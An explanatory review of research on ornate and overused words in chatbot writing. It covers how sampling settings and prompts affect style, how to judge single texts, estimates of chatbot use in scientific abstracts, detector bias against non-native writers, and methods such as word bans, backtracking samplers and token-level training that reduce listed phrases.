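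The linguists found no systematic effect of temperature in either language. When a program grouped the models by style, it very often placed the two temperature settings of the same model together. There were exceptions, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which were close together at a temperature of 1 but fell into different main groups at 0.

The largest exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo in completion mode, in which the model continues a given text. In English it matched human style very well at a temperature of 1 but had the second-worst score at 0. The poor score may reflect repetition rather than a change of style. Milička and colleagues report that models at a temperature of 0 sometimes repeat the same sentence or paragraph, and this model did so in Czech.

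This null result doesn't settle the question for single words. Most of the features behind Biber's dimensions are grammatical, and "a tapestry of visitors" has the same grammar as "a mixture of visitors". If the rate of "tapestry" rose from 100 to 300 per million words, a reader would find one more "tapestry" in every 5,000 words. That would triple the word's overuse ratio but hardly change the dimension scores. The linguists also judged the effect from how the models grouped together, a method that could miss a small but consistent change.

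### Evidence about vocabulary

Milička and colleagues also counted the stock phrase "a testament to the". It occurs 163 times per million words in the English model texts and never in the human collection, where the shorter "testament to" occurs seven times per million. The phrase appears in text from tuned models from several companies but is rare or absent in text from base models. The published figures don't compare temperatures, but this could be done by counting the phrase in the texts, which are available for download.

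They did measure lexical diversity at both temperatures, in moving windows of 100 words. It was at least as high at temperature 1 as at 0 for every model except DeepSeek's in Czech. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) reports a similar increase in vocabulary diversity for Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all eight task categories. For GPT-4o, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the diversity scores by only 0.03 to 0.06, and its scores at temperature 1 ranged from 0.49 to 0.75.

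Temperature clearly affects which words appear, but it's hard to say more than that. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) cites early work on an older kind of neural network, in which temperature strongly affected word frequencies and the text was most like natural language at one particular temperature. Those networks had no chat tuning, so the results may not carry over to chatbots.

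Detectors give indirect evidence that much of a model's style survives a change of temperature. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 1,000 documents at each of the temperatures 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Lexical diversity was the most useful feature for identifying them at every temperature, and accuracy fell only modestly as the temperature rose. *Learn-to-Distance* (2026) tested a detector on temperatures absent from its training data, and the detector worked almost as well as it did on temperatures included in that data. Neither result shows that the surviving features are ornate.

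### Why tuned models may respond less to temperature

Tuning a model can leave its temperature setting with little effect. If a tuned model gives one token a probability of 0.98, lowering the temperature can raise that probability by at most 0.02.

D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, had three versions of OLMo 3 7B write stories at temperatures from 0.2 to 1 and with top-p from 0.85 to 1. A program then compared each story with two others and picked the one with the more similar plot. When one of the two was by the same model as the first story, the program picked it 99.2% of the time for the fine-tuned version at a temperature of 0.2, and 76.9% of the time at 1. Temperature had little effect on the versions after DPO and after reinforcement learning, and top-p had no consistent effect on any version.

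The study measured plots, which depend on much more than the choice between two verbs. But its result is consistent with the idea that preference training has already concentrated the probabilities, much as a lower temperature would. Raising such a model's temperature to 1 restores only the tuned distribution, which is narrower than the base model's.

Metaphors are closer to ornate phrasing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. Most answers compared time to a river. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and the next most common image, a sculptor, appeared in 18.4%, with some answers offering several metaphors. At these settings,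 the preference for rivers must come almost entirely from the models and the prompt.

Jiang and colleagues also tried a temperature of 2 with min-p on 100 other open-ended requests. Even then, 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity score above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues object that 20 to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas also score above 0.8, so some of the similarity comes from answering the same request. They also argue that min-p may not increase diversity, in which case the test provides little evidence about other settings.

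Both studies asked for a metaphor, so they can't show whether temperature makes a model use one where a plain statement would do.

### System prompts and the chat format

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* also tested a much longer system prompt, a leaked copy of the one ChatGPT used in 2023. The effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo was large and fairly even across English genres. With the long prompt, the model's style was closer to that of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o than to its own style with the short prompt. The long prompt gave one of the poorest matches to human texts in English, but one of the better matches in Czech, where the shift was also strong.

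Factors other than length and persona may also have contributed to the difference. The short system prompt asked for the same style, while the long one said nothing about continuing a text, so the linguists had to follow each passage with a brief instruction to continue it. The model also refused to continue 7% of the English texts with the long prompt and none with the short one. The experiment shows that the prompt as a whole can greatly change style, but not which part of it caused the change.

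Even without a system prompt, a chatbot usually receives more than the user's words, because a chat template wraps each message in special markers that show whether the user or the assistant is speaking. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same requests with the full template and as bare instructions. The answers were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. For one set of story openings, removing the template doubled Llama 3 8B's variety score from 0.19 to 0.38.

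Plain labels such as "user" and "assistant" also reduced variety, though less than the full template did. Raising the temperature increased variety less when the template was present. Yun and colleagues suggest that tuned models learn to associate the chat format with a narrow range of answers. To test this, they fine-tuned a small Llama model on instructions without any markers. On eight of nine tasks, its answers were more varied than those of a model trained and prompted with the template.

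On this explanation, the chat format only triggers habits learned during tuning. It still complicates comparisons between base and tuned models, because usually only the tuned model receives the chat markers. Yun and colleagues didn't count ornate words, but they found that a reward model gave higher scores to answers written with the template, although such models can reward jargon for its own sake.

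### Personas and style instructions

Martínez and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to answer in ten roles. Playing a five-year-old lowered its lexical diversity, while the age, sex and social class of adult characters made little difference. Playing an erudite person with a rich vocabulary increased diversity across all the essays in a category taken together, but hardly at all within single essays. The model may have used more unusual words from one essay to the next without repeating itself less in any of them. In the same experiment, the child's role also lowered Llama 3 8B's lexical diversity but didn't significantly change Mistral 7B's.

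A personality setting can also make a model use particular words more often, as ChatGPT's "Nerdy" setting did with "goblin". But *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) found that the model varied its style between genres only to a limited extent, and only when given careful, explicit instructions.

Asking for variety has mixed results. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably made answers more diverse. In Yun and colleagues' tests, encouraging a model to be creative greatly increased the variety of its news topics but more than halved the variety score for its book recommendations. D K and Hatzel showed models all the earlier stories and asked for one as different as possible, yet the plots remained much more alike than those of human writers.

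Style instructions can also interfere with the task. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) found that system prompts specifying a role or style were associated with less accurate and less consistent answers. Some models prioritized the style over the question, and their reasoning became unnatural or off-topic.

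## How can a single text be checked, and does ornate wording show that a model wrote it?

Word counts over thousands of texts can show that a model overuses "tapestry", but a teacher or an editor usually has a single text to judge. Anyone can check that text for ornate wording without knowing who wrote it, though working out the author is much harder. Ornate wording alone is weak evidence of a chatbot, because people write that way too and newer models use the best-known ornate words less often.

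### Checking a text for ornate wording

The check consists of trying a plainer wording in place of each suspect phrase:

1. Mark each word or phrase that looks more elaborate than it needs to be.
2. Replace it with the plainest wording that fits the sentence.
3. Ask what meaning the reader has lost. If the answer is nothing, or only a claim that the writer can't support, the original is ornate.
4. Count the ornate phrases per 100 words, and do the same for several texts of the same genre.

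Here is an invented paragraph from a town council's newsletter:

> The council commenced trials of the new bus route in May. The service plays a pivotal role in connecting the hospital with the station, and it has garnered considerable enthusiasm from passengers. Ridership rose 12% in June, underscoring the transformative power of public transport. Drivers have meticulously documented every delay.

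| Marked phrase | Plainer wording | Meaning lost | Ornate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| commenced trials of | began testing | none | yes |
| plays a pivotal role in connecting | connects | a vague claim of importance | yes |
| garnered considerable enthusiasm from passengers | passengers like it | none | yes |
| Ridership | passenger numbers | the number of trips, as opposed to people | no |
| underscoring the transformative power of public transport | (delete) | a claim that one month's figures can't support | yes |
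| meticulously documented | recorded | a claim about the drivers' care | yes, unless the writer knows it is true |

With the plainer wording, the paragraph has 31 words instead of 50:

The council began testing the new bus route in May. It connects the hospital with the station, and passengers like it. Ridership rose 12% in June. Drivers have recorded every delay.

Sometimes the check turns up a fact that the ornate phrase left out. If the "pivotal" new route is the only direct bus between the hospital and the station, the writer should say that instead.

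The original has five ornate phrases in 50 words, or ten per 100 words. If ten older newsletters from the same council average one per 100 words, the paragraph is unusually ornate for its genre. If they average nine, it is typical of the newsletter, though the plainer wording would still be better. The sample is very small, so one phrase more or less changes the rate by two per 100 words.

Whether an omitted detail counts as lost meaning depends on the purpose of the text. The guide that Shaib and colleagues wrote for their editors includes a 36-word sentence about a drink that gave the writer "a sense of satisfaction and contentment that permeated my entire being". Their plain version, "I enjoyed the coffee", leaves out the barista's skill and care, which the original mentions. That omission wouldn't matter in a diary, but it might in a café review.

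### Do editors agree?

Shaib and colleagues asked 19 people who work in fields such as writing, linguistics and language technology to define "slop" and list its main characteristics. Most associated it with faults in content and structure. Nine mentioned irrelevance, seven factual errors, and seven repetition. Only one named needlessly complex words, but another five named verbosity, which the guide defines broadly enough to include "flowery" language, so more than one may have had ornate phrasing in mind.

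The researchers then hired professional copy-editors to apply the resulting list of faults. Five tried it out, and three of them, each with 15 to 30 years' experience, marked the rest of the texts. These were news articles of several hundred words and short answers to search queries. The editors first said whether a text was slop overall, then highlighted the bad passages and labeled the faults. All three marked the same 45 articles and 10 answers, which allowed the researchers to compare them:

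| Editors | Share of highlighted passages that overlap | Agreement on "slop" (kappa) | Agreement on "slop" (AC1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| A and C | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| B and C | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. AC1 is similar but works better when one answer is much more common than the other, and here the editors called only about a third of the texts slop. By either measure, they hardly agreed on whether a text as a whole was slop. They agreed somewhat more on the news articles alone, where AC1 ranged from 0.12 to 0.42.

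The editors agreed much better about which passages were bad. The overlap figures aren't corrected for chance, though, and editor C highlighted about ten passages per text, compared with five for A and three for B. The more one editor highlights, the more likely another's passages are to overlap. Because editors highlight different amounts, one person should mark both the suspect text and the comparison texts. Otherwise, a difference in density might only reflect who did the marking.

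These results suggest that checking phrases one at a time is more reliable than judging the whole text at once. They don't show how well editors would agree about ornate wording alone. For their final analysis, the researchers grouped complex words with verbosity, fluency and tone, and the three editors agreed poorly on that group (an AC1 of 0.24).

Chatbots did badly at the same job. Shaib and colleagues gave the editors' guide to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini. The models labelled only 3 to 8% of the texts as slop, while the editors labelled 34%. When GPT-5 was asked to highlight the bad passages, only 14% of the text it highlighted matched the editors' highlights, and it missed 89% of what they had marked. Including up to five worked examples in the prompt hardly helped.

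When asked about one fault at a time, GPT-5 found some fault in 80% of the articles, close to the editors' 82%. That closeness was misleading, because GPT-5's highlights covered on average only 3% of the text that the editors had marked for that fault. A small Qwen model that the researchers trained for the task did better, with about 30% on both measures. The editors disagreed among themselves, so no program could have matched all of them, but GPT-5 agreed with them far less than they agreed with one another. A chatbot asked to list the ornate phrases in a draft will therefore probably miss many.

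### Estimating chatbot use across millions of texts

Researchers can estimate how many texts in a large collection involved a chatbot without identifying any of them. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed the idea from studies of excess deaths during the COVID pandemic. Using 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed, they calculated what share of each year's abstracts contained a given word. They extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to get an expected share for 2024, then compared it with the actual share in two ways:

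excess gap = actual share − expected share

excess ratio = actual share / expected share

The ratio of observed to expected frequency highlights rare words such as "delves", which appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, while the difference between the two highlights common words such as "potential". The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

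In 2024, 454 words were unusually common. The previous peak was 190 words in 2021, nearly all of them related to the pandemic. Of the 2024 words, 379 were style words rather than content words, and two thirds of those were verbs. A disease or discovery would not explain a sudden rise in "showcasing", so Kobak and colleagues attribute these increases to chatbots.

If chatbots caused the whole increase in the use of "potential", they must have processed at least 5.2% of the abstracts. The true figure would be higher, because a chatbot can edit an abstract without adding that word. The researchers therefore counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a group. The gap was 13.6 percentage points for a group of 291 rarer style words and 13.4 for a separate group of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights". They averaged the two to estimate that chatbots processed at least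 13.5% of abstracts in 2024, or about 200,000 papers a year.

The method can't identify which abstracts those were, as Kobak and colleagues state. In a later study, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) found "these" in 50% of abstracts from December 2025, compared with an expected 33%. Even if chatbots account for the whole difference, about two thirds of the abstracts with "these" would have contained it anyway, and the count doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

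"Delves" seems to be an exception. By the 2024 figures, only about one in 28 of the abstracts with the word would have contained it without chatbots. But that is an average over a whole field, and it would be badly wrong for a scientist who had used "delves" for years. Some of the extra uses may come from people who picked up the word from chatbots and wrote it themselves. An author who asked a chatbot to polish one sentence would also count the same as one who had it write the whole abstract.

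### The newer and higher estimate

Holzwarth and colleagues also showed that the gap between actual and expected shares is too low an estimate. An abstract that would have contained "these" anyway can't reveal a chatbot's involvement, so they compared the excess only with the remaining abstracts:

minimum share processed = (actual − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.25

The simple gap for the same word is only 0.17. They tried word groups of different sizes, took the highest reliable result, and estimated that 68% of abstracts in December 2025 showed signs of a chatbot. The figure for full papers was 89%, counting any paper with at least one affected paragraph. Their estimate for 2024 is 31% of abstracts, more than twice the earlier estimate of 13.5%, although they used a different collection of papers.

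The researchers tested the calculation on simulated texts, and it came within two percentage points of the true share every time. In the simulation, the human rate of each word was known, but for the real data the researchers projected the 2025 rate from 2018 to 2022. If people have since started using these words more in their own writing, the estimate is too high. The estimate does fit a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of respondents said they used chatbots for help with writing.

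The same study shows that a list of suspect words reveals little about a single paper. Holzwarth and colleagues used a fixed list of 251 words to compare countries. In 2022, nearly all of which preceded ChatGPT's release, 83% of papers already contained at least one of these words, rising to 92% in countries where most people speak English as a first language. An editor who treated any listed word as proof that a model was used would have wrongly flagged most of these papers.

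### What a single word can show

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model wrote a text that contains a certain word:

P(model | word) = P(word | model) × P(model) / [P(word | model) × P(model) + P(word | human) × P(human)]

Suppose a word appears in 20% of model texts and 1% of human texts, and that models wrote 10% of the texts in question. Then:

P(model | word) = 0.20 × 0.10 / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90) = 0.02 / 0.029 = 69%

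In a batch of 1,000 texts, the word would appear in 20 of the 100 model texts and 9 of the 900 human texts. People would therefore have written 9 of the 29 texts containing the word, nearly a third, even though a model text is 20 times as likely as a human text to contain it.

The words that models overuse change from one version to the next. If newer models use this word in only 2% of their texts, it will appear in 2 model texts and 9 human ones, and the probability that a text containing it came from a model falls to 18%. Someone still relying on the word as a sign of model writing, as they had learned to do in 2024, would be wrong about roughly four out of five texts they flagged.

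The result also depends heavily on how common model texts are to begin with:

| Share of texts written by models | Word in 20% of model texts | Word in 2% of model texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 2% |
| 10% | 69% | 18% |
| 50% | 95% | 67% |

The human rate matters just as much, and it varies between writers. For a formal writer who uses the word in 10% of their texts instead of 1%, the probability would be only 18%, even with the older model.

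A second suspect word probably adds less evidence than the first, because someone who writes "intricate" is likely to write "pivotal" too. If each word is 20 times as likely in a model text, multiplying the two ratios raises the odds that a model wrote the text by a factor of 400, and the probability from 10% to 98%. But this calculation assumes that a person who uses one of the words is no more likely than others to use the second, so it probably overstates the evidence.

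### Are people adopting the words?

If people pick up overused words from chatbots, they use those words more often themselves, and each word becomes weaker evidence that a model wrote the text. This is hard to detect in written texts, because a chatbot may have supplied the word, so researchers have turned to unscripted speech.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22.1 million words of conversation from 17 science and technology podcasts, recorded before and after 2022. Of 34 words that earlier research had linked to chatbots, 20 occurred in the recordings, and 14 of these became more common while six became less common. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled, while "crucial" and "realm" declined significantly. On a weighted average, use of the words rose by about 23%, compared with a non-significant 3% for a set of synonyms, such as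 "explore" and "examine" for "delve".

Some of this rise may have other causes. "Align" rose significantly, for example, but it is also a technical term in AI, which science podcasts now discuss more. Lex Fridman's podcast also supplied a much larger share of the words in the later period than in the earlier one. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether chatbots caused the change or the words were already spreading.

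A much larger study, *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, gives better evidence that chatbots were responsible. It covers 737,083 hours of podcasts, which the researchers screened for spontaneous speech using a program. For each word, they built an expected trend from other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than expected, and in slightly fewer sports episodes than expected.

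Use of "delve" peaked in mid-2024 and then fell to 15% below the expected level in science and technology. By then the word had become notorious, and newer models had largely stopped using it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" are still above their expected levels.

The researchers also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each object, the chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. Because the choice of synonym was random, the chatbot must have caused the difference. But the words were ordinary, and the researchers measured the effect only minutes later.

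An increase of this size weakens the evidence from a word but does not eliminate it. If the human rate in the Bayes example rose by 44%, from 1% to 1.44%, the probability that a model wrote the text would fall from 69% to 61%. The change in the models' own vocabulary had a much larger effect, lowering the probability to 18%.

### How well can experienced readers tell?

Readers can use many clues besides vocabulary to recognize model-written text, and some recognize it very well. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, collected 150 articles from American newspapers and magazines. They had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro write 150 more with the same titles and subtitles. Nine native English speakers judged whether a person or a model had written the articles, without feedback on their answers.

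Four of the readers didn't use chatbots for writing. On a first batch of 60 articles, they caught 57% of the model articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. One of their mistakes was to treat any "fancy" or rare word as a sign of a model.

The other five regularly used chatbots for writing and knew which words and phrases models overused. Their majority vote was right about 299 of the 300 articles. Neither paraphrasing the model articles nor telling o1-pro to avoid a list of the readers' own clues fooled the majority.

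The readers' most common clue was vocabulary, which they mentioned in 53% of their explanations. They also mentioned sentence structure (36%), grammar, originality and the style of quotations. For instance, they noticed that journalists repeat "says" while models vary it with "notes" and "explains". Vocabulary also misled them, appearing in 31% of the explanations for wrongly flagging a human article, typically because the journalist had used a word like "delve" or "crucial".

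Individual readers were much less reliable than the vote. One caught only 59% of the model articles, and another wrongly flagged 12% of the human ones. The reader who caught the fewest took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and missed all 30 o1-pro articles written to avoid detection.

Russell and colleagues showed their readers equal numbers of human and model articles. The last column of this table gives the estimated share of flags that would be right if models had written only 10% of the texts, calculated with Bayes' rule. Pangram is a commercial detector.

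| Who or what judged | Model articles caught | Human articles flagged | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who didn't write with chatbots (GPT-4o articles only) | 57% | 52% | 11% |
| One experienced reader, on average | 87% | 5.6% | 63% |
| Pangram | 98% | 2% | 84% |

If models wrote 10% of the texts, a flag from an inexperienced reader would barely change the probability that a given text was one of them. The majority vote of the experienced readers flagged none of the 150 human articles, but that sample is too small to show that it never would. Even if the vote wrongly flagged 2% of human articles, it would have about a 1 in 20 chance of making no errors in a sample this size.

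These were professionally edited American articles, and the models date from 2024. Readers who are good at spotting GPT-4o's writing might do worse with text from a 2026 model or with student essays.

### False accusations

The best-known evidence that automatic detectors are unfair concerns plain wording rather than ornate wording. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on essays by American eighth graders. The detectors were almost always right about the American essays, but Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), reports that they wrongly flagged an average of 61% of the 91 TOEFL essays as machine-written. Of those 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

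This is probably because many detectors treat predictable text as machine-written, and writers with a limited vocabulary tend to choose predictable words. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT improve the word choice in the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. Simplifying the American essays led the detectors to flag more. Ornate wording also made ChatGPT's own writing harder for these detectors to identify. Telling it to rewrite its college admission essays in "literary language" cut the highest detection rate from 100% to 13%.

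That explanation doesn't hold for every language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) finds that essays by non-native writers of Czech are on average less predictable than those by native writers.

Newer detectors still give very different results on the same human texts. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 public detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers of English. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the share wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100% across detectors. Four detectors that rely on simple measures of predictability flagged nearly all the manuscripts, perhaps because their standard cutoffs don't suit academic prose. A low false-positive rate isn't enough to make a detector useful. Binoculars flagged almost none of the manuscripts, but in the study by Russell and colleagues it caught only 40% or 67% of model articles, depending on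 the cutoff.

The manuscripts came from an editing company, so Park and colleagues could also compare each one before and after a professional editor revised it. The editors' modest changes made words slightly longer and sentences slightly shorter. A detector called MAGE wrongly flagged 16.7% of the originals and 7.6% of the edited versions, while Fast-DetectGPT's rate of false flags rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. The author and the content stayed the same, so these detectors were responding to style. One of the researchers works for the editing company, and the study tested no commercial detectors, which schools may be more likely to use.

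People who write formally may also be falsely accused of using AI. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) describe an autistic professor who was accused of using AI to write emails, and an autistic student who described her own writing as "formulaic". They also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for schoolwork. The rate was twice as high among Black teenagers as among white and Latino teenagers.

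Chambers and Kelley tested whether detectors are biased against autistic writers by running a 2019 OpenAI detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The difference is statistically significant but small, and forum membership is only a rough guide to who is autistic. Average word length had no significant effect on the detector's scores. The same detector, it appears, flagged 93% of the manuscripts in the study by Park and colleagues, so the kind of text seems to affect its results far more than whether the writer is autistic.

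Non-native English writers can now be suspected of using a model whether their style is plain or elaborate. The detectors of 2023 mistook plain, predictable English for model output, and inexperienced readers can make the same mistake with elaborate English. Holzwarth and colleagues found that by 2025, papers from countries where most people don't speak English as a first language contained words from their list almost as often as papers from English-speaking countries. A chatbot can help these authors write the formal English that journals expect, but *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* warns that readers may take words like "delve" as a sign of low skill or uncritical use of AI.

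## Can ornate wording be reduced without harming the text?

Users and developers can remove most uses of a listed word or phrase without obvious damage to the text, using methods that range from a one-line instruction to further training. It is much less certain that the replacements are plainer.

### Instructions to avoid certain words

The simplest remedy is to tell the model what to avoid, which developers do in their system prompts, as OpenAI did with mentions of goblins. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, suggests reading such a prompt as a list of what the model used to do before its developer told it to stop. According to *Evolution of Claude system prompts*, Anthropic told a Sonnet model in one prompt not to say "genuinely" or "honestly". Models don't always follow such instructions. ChatGPT used to ignore requests to stop using em dashes, and Engadget's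 *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reports that OpenAI announced a fix in November 2025.

The party game Taboo provides a stricter test, because a player has to describe a target word without using five related words. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave two open models 194 Italian Taboo cards and asked for descriptions of at most 30 words. When the prompt didn't list the forbidden words, a quarter to a third of the descriptions followed the rules. With the list, 91% of Gemma 3 4B's descriptions did. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the rate was 97% when it reasoned before answering and 72% when it didn't.

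The instruction may have made the clues vaguer. When Gemma also played the guesser, the target was among its ten most likely answers for 11% of the cards, compared with 17% when a program blocked the forbidden words during generation instead. Candussio and colleagues suspect that the instruction made the model overcautious, though the difference is only 11 cards.

Five words are also easy to avoid. A chatbot that has to avoid 200 words throughout a 2,000-word essay has far more chances to use one by mistake.

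General requests about style seem to have less effect. In *Visual Fingerprints for LLM Generation Comparison* (2026), researchers told GPT-4o to adopt an average human style and hide its advanced writing skills, but its stories became only slightly more like human ones. Showing a model examples of a person's writing helps somewhat. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), the output was closer to the author's style with five examples than with none, but not as close as the author's own texts. Neither experiment tested simply asking the model to write plainly.

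### Does naming a word make a model use it?

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) warn in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* that forbidding a topic in a prompt can backfire, because mentioning the topic makes a model more likely to bring it up, much as people think of a pink elephant when told not to.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested whether telling a model not to use a word makes it avoid that word. The test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and 2,500 prompts that each had one natural answer, such as "The capital of France is". Rana asked for a one-word answer, with and without an instruction not to use the natural one, and compared that word's probability in the two cases. A ban counted as successful if the model's top answer was a different word.

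| | Word unlikely before the ban (under 20%) | Word likely before the ban (80% or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that broke the ban | 5% | 44% |
| Change in the word's probability where the ban worked | −2 points | −90 points |
| Change where the ban failed | +41 points | −19 points |
| Average change over all prompts | about +1 point | −56 points |

The rise of 41 points comes from only 62 of 1,004 prompts, so it is weaker evidence of backfiring than it appears. The definition also accounts for part of the rise, since an unlikely word has to become more likely before it can be the top answer. The averages, which follow from Rana's figures, avoid this problem and suggest that a ban helps a lot when the model was about to use the word but does nothing useful otherwise. A user would therefore do better to list the few words that a model overuses than to paste in every suspect word from the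 internet.

Ornate words should be easier to avoid than "Paris", because a sentence almost always works without them. But a ban may weaken over a long conversation. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that the forbidden concept rebounded right after the instruction, and more strongly when a longer or related text followed. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found a milder effect. A forbidden concept was still detectable in the models' internal activations, but less clearly than when the prompt simply mentioned it. Even so, listing the forbidden words in the Taboo experiment prevented far more violations than it could have caused.

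### Backing up and choosing again

Paech and colleagues built software that enforces a list of overused words and phrases instead of relying on instructions. They first had each model write 2,000 stories from Reddit prompts. A program then calculated the overuse ratio of each word and each two- or three-word sequence, ignoring small words such as "the". The human baseline combined general word frequencies with Reddit fiction and old books from Project Gutenberg. For a list of 2,000 entries, the program took 1,000 words, 500 pairs and 500 triples.

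Such a list measures overuse, so many of its entries aren't ornate. When the researchers profiled 67 models, "flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for nearly all of them. "Nodded" was on the list for 73% of them, though it is already the plain word. "A profound sense", another common entry, is a better example of ornate phrasing.

Many programs can ban single tokens, but this also blocks other words. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", the program has to ban "cat", and the model can no longer write any other word that starts with that token. Token bans with a list of 8,000 entries reduced the quality score of Gemma 3 12B's stories from 68 to 28 out of 100. Candussio and colleagues had better results with token bans, but they banned only five words at a time.

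The Antislop sampler avoids the problem by waiting until a whole listed phrase has appeared:

1. After each new token, the program checks whether the text contains a listed phrase.
2. If it does, the program deletes the text back to the start of the phrase.
3. It lowers the probability of the phrase's first token at that point.
4. It chooses again among the reasonably likely tokens, using min-p, and the model continues from there.

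The reduction depends on a strength s between 0 and 1:

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

At full strength, the ban is practically absolute. A lower strength allows a listed word when nothing else fits. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and "mural" 0.0005. With s = 0.2, the probability of "tapestry" falls to 0.0099, but "mural" is still about a twentieth as likely. If min-p removes words less than a tenth as likely as the top word, it removes "mural" and keeps "tapestry". With s = 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of listed phrases from ordinary stories and still allowed them when a prompt explicitly asked for them.

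At full strength, it removed every listed phrase from Gemma's stories, and the quality score rose slightly. It can also search for patterns in which some words vary, and it eliminated "It's not X, it's Y" sentences from a small Qwen model's output.

The drawback is that frequent backing up slows text generation. The rate fell by 69% with a list of 1,000 entries and by 96% with one of 8,000, so the same text took about 3 to 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues describe these as worst cases, since few users need such long lists.

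The sampler leaves the model unchanged and takes each replacement from the model's own probabilities. The model therefore already assigned some probability to coherent alternatives, but less than to the overused phrases. This fits any of the explanations in which training raises the probability of certain phrases.

### Training on a single token

To avoid the loss of speed, Paech and colleagues also trained the preference into the model. Their method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), trains on the points where the sampler had to back up. In one example, which starts with "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara" and the chosen ones include "Nadia" and "Freya". Training adjusts only the choice at that point, while ordinary preference training compares whole answers.

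The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, has three parts:

loss = preference + λ₁ × target drift + λ₂ × other drift

The preference part makes the chosen tokens score higher than the rejected one. Let Δ be a chosen token's raw score minus the rejected token's score, and m the lead that training aims for:

preference = sum of w × ln(1 + e^(m − Δ)) / sum of w

w = (m − Δ) / m, but never below 0 or above 1

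The sums cover all the chosen tokens. With the default m of 2, a chosen token that trails the rejected token by one point has a weight of 1, and one that leads by one point has a weight of 0.5. Once it leads by two points, which makes it about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected token, its weight is 0 and training stops trying to widen the lead.

The other two parts limit how far scores can move from the original model's. If y is a token's new score and y₀ its original one:

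target drift = average of max(|y − y₀| − τ, 0)², over the chosen and rejected tokens

other drift = average of (y − y₀)², over all other tokens

The chosen and rejected tokens can move by up to τ without penalty, but every other token incurs a penalty for any change. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of these penalties. When the researchers effectively disabled the stopping point, another safeguard, the model collapsed into repeating single words. Without the penalty on target drift, its quality score fell to 40.

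They compared FTPO with DPO on the same training pairs:

| Version of Gemma 3 12B | Entries on the list | Listed phrases removed | Story quality | Long-story quality | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
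| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

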